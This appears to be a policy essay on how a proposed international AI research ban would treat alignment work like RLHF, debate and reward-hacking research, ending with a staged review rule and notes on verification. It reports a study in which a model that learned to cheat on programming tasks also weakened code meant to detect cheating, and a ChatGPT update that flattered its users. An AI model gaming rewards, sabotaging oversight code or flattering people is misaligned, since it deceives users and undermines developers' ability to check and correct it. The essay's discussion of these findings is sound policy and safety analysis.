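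A fourth group of researchers is trying to help people judge work they can't check alone, for example through debate between AI systems. In April 2025, researchers at MIT estimated how often a weaker language model could successfully oversee a stronger one in debate and three other games. They measured the gap in strength on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger side should win about ten games for each one it loses. At a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded in about 52% of debates and less than 14% of the time in each of the other games.

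The last line of work studies how training on judgments goes wrong. A model may learn to flatter its users, or to earn reward in ways its developers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had shown a model documents explaining how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks it could pass by cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways it hadn't been trained to. In 12% of tests, for example, it weakened code meant to help detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared.

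### Where the verdicts conflict

The table applies one version of each definition. The effect column uses the text of Article VIII in the MIRI draft, and the list column uses the entry "post-training algorithms". In the intent column, a project is exempt if its plan, its budget and the use of its results point mainly to safety.

| Line of work | By effect | By list | By intent |
|---|---|---|---|
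| Better reward models | Probably restricted | Restricted | Restricted in a product team, perhaps exempt in a safety team |
| Feedback from AI judges | Probably restricted | Restricted | Depends on what the judge rewards |
| Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Debate and other help for human judges | Allowed while it works poorly | Allowed with finished models, restricted once used in training | Exempt |
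| Studies of flattery and reward hacking | Studies allowed, cures arguable | Studies allowed, cures restricted | Exempt |

The three definitions agree only on how to classify training that uses automatic checking, and they agree whether or not it gives a model new abilities. This training also has the least to do with human preferences, so drafters who had RLHF in mind and restricted "learning from human judgements" would have missed the research that has probably improved capabilities most since ChatGPT.

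An effect-based rule gives a perverse result for debate. Debate doesn't threaten a treaty as long as weak judges can't rely on it. If it began to work, developers could use it to train models on tasks that no person can evaluate, which might be what they need to far exceed human performance. An assessor following Article VIII would therefore allow the research until it succeeded and then restrict it, just when safety researchers wanted to use it. An intent-based rule avoids this problem but would let companies use the results to train stronger models, unless another rule stopped them.

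Research on reward models is also hard to separate from research on reward hacking, because the fix for reward hacking is often a better reward model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because the new version flattered its users. The company partly blamed an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To fix such a fault, a developer needs a reward that doesn't go up when the model flatters people. Under an intent-based rule, a safety team could study the flattery, but the product team might not be allowed to fix it. Under a list that banned post-training algorithms, neither team could develop a new method to fix it.

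It would be strange for a halt that might last for decades to ban repairs to existing models. The MIRI draft lets people go on using these models, so they would have to live with any faults that were illegal to fix. The draft's "controlled" class would permit monitoring such repairs, which seems clearly better than banning them.

### What a rule strict enough for 2017 would also have caught

A rule could have restricted RLHF in 2017 only if it was very broad or required very little evidence. Either kind of rule would also have restricted other research, including safety research that had little known effect on capabilities. Three examples from that year give some idea of how much.

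The work closest to RLHF, *Trial without Error*, came out a month after the paper by Christiano and colleagues. In it, a group that included Owain Evans, then at Oxford, had a person watch a system learn to play Atari games and block any of its moves that would cause a catastrophe. A second model learned to predict what the person would block and then took over the blocking. It prevented every simple catastrophe but only reduced the number of complicated ones.

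Also in June 2017, researchers at MIT described a way to make image-recognition systems harder to fool. They trained a network on images altered to trick it, a method called adversarial training. The resulting network was more resistant to attack but less accurate on ordinary photographs, recognising about 87% of them in a standard test, compared with about 95% for the same kind of network with normal training.

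The third example is *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which DeepMind published in November 2017. Its lead author was Jan Leike, a co-author of the first RLHF paper. The paper presented very simple games that test for unsafe behavior, such as resisting interruption or causing needless damage on the way to a goal. Two standard learning algorithms of the time did badly on them.

| Rule that would restrict RLHF in 2017 | Human blocking of bad moves | Adversarial training | Gridworld tests |
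|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deep reinforcement learning | Restricted | Allowed | Restricted |
| Ban on training models on human judgements of behavior | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ban on anything that might let developers use AI for more tasks | Restricted | Restricted | Arguable |
| Exemption only for research on worst-case failures | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The rule in the last row, based on Ngo's classification by type of research, looks the best by far because it leaves all three safety methods unrestricted and does not exempt RLHF. But Ngo published the classification in 2024, when it was already known how RLHF had turned out, and used RLHF as an example, so it is unsurprising that the rule classifies RLHF correctly.

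People discuss RLHF because ChatGPT succeeded, so using it as the test case means judging a rule by a single example selected for its outcome. This test can show that a rule would have missed something important, but not how often the rule would restrict research unnecessarily, so even a rule that banned all AI research would pass.

Suppose, using invented figures, that safety researchers had published 100 methods by 2017 and that two of them would later have a large effect on capabilities. If a strict rule restricted both, along with 30 of the other 98, only 2 of the 32 restricted methods, or about 6%, would have warranted restriction. Any rule for identifying something rare will have a similarly low success rate unless it produces very few false alarms.

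A rule with a low success rate can still be worth having. In this example, the rule restricts 15 harmless methods for each harmful one, so it is worth having if missing a harmful method is more than 15 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. Someone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction could easily accept that ratio. But the harmless methods restricted here are safety research. If that research would have reduced the same risk, restricting it is also very harmful, and the ratio may be far below 15.

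A fairer test of a rule would start with everything that safety researchers published in one year, whatever came of it. Assessors who didn't know the outcomes would classify each paper, and someone would then count the misses and false alarms. That would be hard for 2017, because any competent assessor has heard of RLHF. It would be easier for new papers, but their outcomes wouldn't be known for years.

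### Whether a ban would starve alignment research

Some critics think that research restrictions would damage safety work so much that they would defeat their own purpose. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that researchers make AI systems safe through trial and error, so they need capable systems to work on. Belrose's examples of success include RLHF and feedback from AI judges. Belrose answers the objection that these methods also improved capabilities by saying that this proves the point, since "alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable".

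Belrose cites as evidence the period before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI system to study. Many of them wrote theory instead, which in Belrose's view achieved very little and spread misleading ideas. A pause would bring back those conditions. Officials would also have to review safety projects for possible effects on capabilities, which Belrose expects would slow safety research the way drug regulation slows medical research.

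The history supports only part of this argument. RLHF comes from the period that Belrose considers wasted, and its developers worked with Atari games and GPT-2. But Christiano found that most of the follow-up research needed much larger models than he had expected. Only some alignment research can be done on weak systems, and in 2017 even alignment researchers couldn't tell which.

Belrose also assumed a different kind of halt, in which some countries do not take part and researchers have nothing better than GPT-4 to study. A halt agreed now would leave them with much stronger models. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running those models and allow further training within a compute limit that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning would easily have met. Under the compute limit alone, a great deal of alignment research could continue.

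Article VIII is the bigger obstacle because it exempts specific applications but not alignment research. The draft lets its technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, but these apply to the limits on training runs, and an evaluation is much narrower than a new training method. An official could therefore approve a test for reward hacking and ban the research needed to fix it.

One commenter on the MIRI draft agreed with much of it but thought banning AI research was a mistake because it would slow alignment research so badly. The commenter pointed out that besides time, alignment researchers benefit from money, talent, computing power and more capable AI systems, both as research assistants and as objects of study. Another participant replied that researchers who were truly blocked could ask the international authority for more computing power, and that the authority could have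 independent experts check the request. This might work for a government team with a specific experiment in mind, but it is less helpful to a small group that doesn't yet know what it needs, like Christiano's in 2017.

Some supporters of slowing down share part of this worry. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks a wiser civilisation would hold AI back considerably as very powerful systems got closer. (He works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.) But he says the most extreme proposals, which focus on prohibition, can fail to address one of the hardest parts of the problem. A halt is meant to give alignment research more time, so it has to let that research continue.

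Scher and colleagues concede several drawbacks of their plan, including the loss of benefits from AI and of America's technological lead. They don't list slower alignment research, but their defence of a long halt amounts to an answer to that objection. They consider alignment a young field with a very hard problem, and see the failure to stop jailbreaks and reward hacking as evidence that companies are not close to solving it. They also doubt that AI systems can solve it by doing the research themselves. Early systems may be too weak to solve it quickly, stronger ones would be more dangerous to build, and researchers may be unable to trust either kind. On this view, decades of slow progress are better than a few years of fast progress that end in disaster.

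Whether that trade is a good one depends on how much the research slows. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier AI research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If the ban covered alignment research and shrank it just as much, a 40-year halt would produce about five months to four years' worth of alignment work at today's rate, less than a five-year race to superintelligence would produce. If alignment research were exempt and lost only half its effort, the same halt would produce 20 years' worth.

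This sum leaves out a lot. People may use their time better when nobody is racing, and forty years of thinking by a few good researchers can't be reduced to a total of hours. Research done during a race is also of little use if companies don't wait for its results. But the sum shows that the MIRI reply depends on keeping most alignment research out of the banned class. If the ban covers that research, even a very long halt may not achieve much.

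The treaty's supporters have a further reason to care about this. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the field's problems. A ban that slows those researchers would therefore stay in place longer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns of the opposite danger, that companies with money at stake would work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing an agreement whether or not the risk had fallen. The agreement would therefore need alignment research that is both legal and independent of the companies.

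Exempting alignment research might not advance capabilities much, judging by headcount. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts the safety team at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. But RLHF also came from a small team, so headcount is a poor guide to the effects such a team's work may have. It seems reasonable to exempt most alignment research at first, as long as someone reconsiders the exemption for any method that begins to spread.

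### A staged rule

The following rule is this reference's own proposal. It applies to methods for training AI systems on judgements of their outputs, whether a person, another model or a computer program does the judging.

Small-scale work is open. Researchers register a short description of what they plan to do and may then begin without waiting for permission. A method gets a fresh review when one of three things happens:

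- Someone first uses it on a general-purpose language model.
- The total computation used to train a model with it, including the base model, passes 10^22 FLOP.
- Someone starts applying it to a commercial product.

At each review, officials can leave the method open, place it under monitoring or ban a particular use of it. If they don't decide within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, the work goes ahead. They must rely on results where results exist. By the time of the product review, developers would have to show how the same base model performs with and without the method, both on standard tests and in people's ratings. Work that only measures how finished models behave needs no review.

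| Trigger | When RLHF would have fired it | Evidence available | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language model | September 2019 at the latest | Good results on style, summaries that were mostly copied | Leave open |
| More than 10^22 FLOP in total | September 2020 at the latest | A large gain on one task | Monitor |
| Commercial product | October 2020 | The same, plus OpenAI's own statement of commercial interest | Monitor, and require a wider test |

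The 2017 research on robots and Atari games would have stayed unrestricted. Review would have begun with the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, who used GPT-2. A strict official might have started it in mid-2017 because of Christiano's failed prototype, but the language models in that experiment were hardly general-purpose.

The second date is less certain, because the estimate for the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser is only just over the limit. If the true figure was below the limit, the trigger would have fired when OpenAI first applied RLHF to the full-size GPT-3, some time before March 2022.

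The product trigger has the clearest date, which is the date of OpenAI's job advertisement. Officials would have asked for a comparison across many tasks, and OpenAI would have had to produce something like the InstructGPT results before selling the models widely. Later, OpenAI would have had to compare ChatGPT with a version fine-tuned only with supervised learning. Christiano and Habryka could then have used the data to settle much of their argument.

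It is much less clear that the reviews would have stopped anything, since people's ratings and academic tests gave conflicting results in 2022. The staged rule determines when officials have to decide and what evidence they see, but they still need a definition of how large an effect is too large. Its main advantage is that officials can wait to decide until they have some evidence about the method, without having to notice it themselves.

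This rule's triggers follow the route that RLHF is known to have taken, which is the same fault that makes Ngo's classification look so good. The rule does reasonably well on the three safety methods from 2017. The gridworld tests and the human blocking of bad moves would have stayed open in their original form. Adversarial training would have needed a review only if someone used it to train systems on judgements, and only after it reached language models or products.

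It works less well on newer research, which rarely starts small. Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation on language models from the start, so the method would have skipped the open stage. All five of the current lines of work already involve general-purpose language models. A safety researcher who wanted to fine-tune an existing open model would often meet the computation trigger as well, because training the base model alone took more than 10^22 FLOP. In those cases, Belrose's comparison with drug regulation would be fair.

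The best remedy is probably to approve whole categories of work in advance. Officials could give standing permission for small fine-tuning experiments on models that predate the agreement, provided that nobody sells the results. Most studies of reward hacking and much of the work on debate would qualify. The permission should not cover training on automatically checked answers in mathematics and programming, where a training run that uses little compute can produce a large gain.

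### What inspectors could check

Scher's catalogue of verification methods leaves open which research to restrict, but several of the methods would suit a staged rule well.

Registered plans would provide the first sign that a method was moving to language models. Scher thinks software could do much of the reviewing, which would make it far quicker than review by the committees that approve medical experiments. Registration also leaves less room for excuses, because if banned research goes ahead, either officials misjudged the plan or the researchers got around the process, and getting around it is an obvious violation.

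Inspectors could check the computation trigger by having an AI system review the code before a large training run. But they would need to be sure that the review happened every time and that nobody had found a way to trick the system.

Customers' requests in the training data would be useful evidence for the product trigger, but the techniques for proving which data a company used to train a model aren't ready for this yet. Inspectors would have to rely on records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, which they could compare with the company's released products. Employees could report some of what the records miss. Scher models rewards for them on the American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10-30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

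Small-scale work is much harder to check. About half of the innovations in Barnett's survey needed fewer than eight high-end chips, which Scher equates to roughly 10^21 FLOP in total, a tenth of the computation that would trigger a review. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, so a ban on small experiments would mostly restrain people who were willing to obey it. Permitting such work gives up little control that officials could actually exercise, and it gives honest researchers less reason to hide their work.

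The triggers rely on honest reporting to different degrees. A group could try a new method on a language model in secret, and might even train a fairly large one if it had hidden chips. It couldn't sell the result to the public without drawing attention. But inspectors might still have trouble finding out how it had trained the model, as outsiders did with OpenAI's commercial models for most of 2022.
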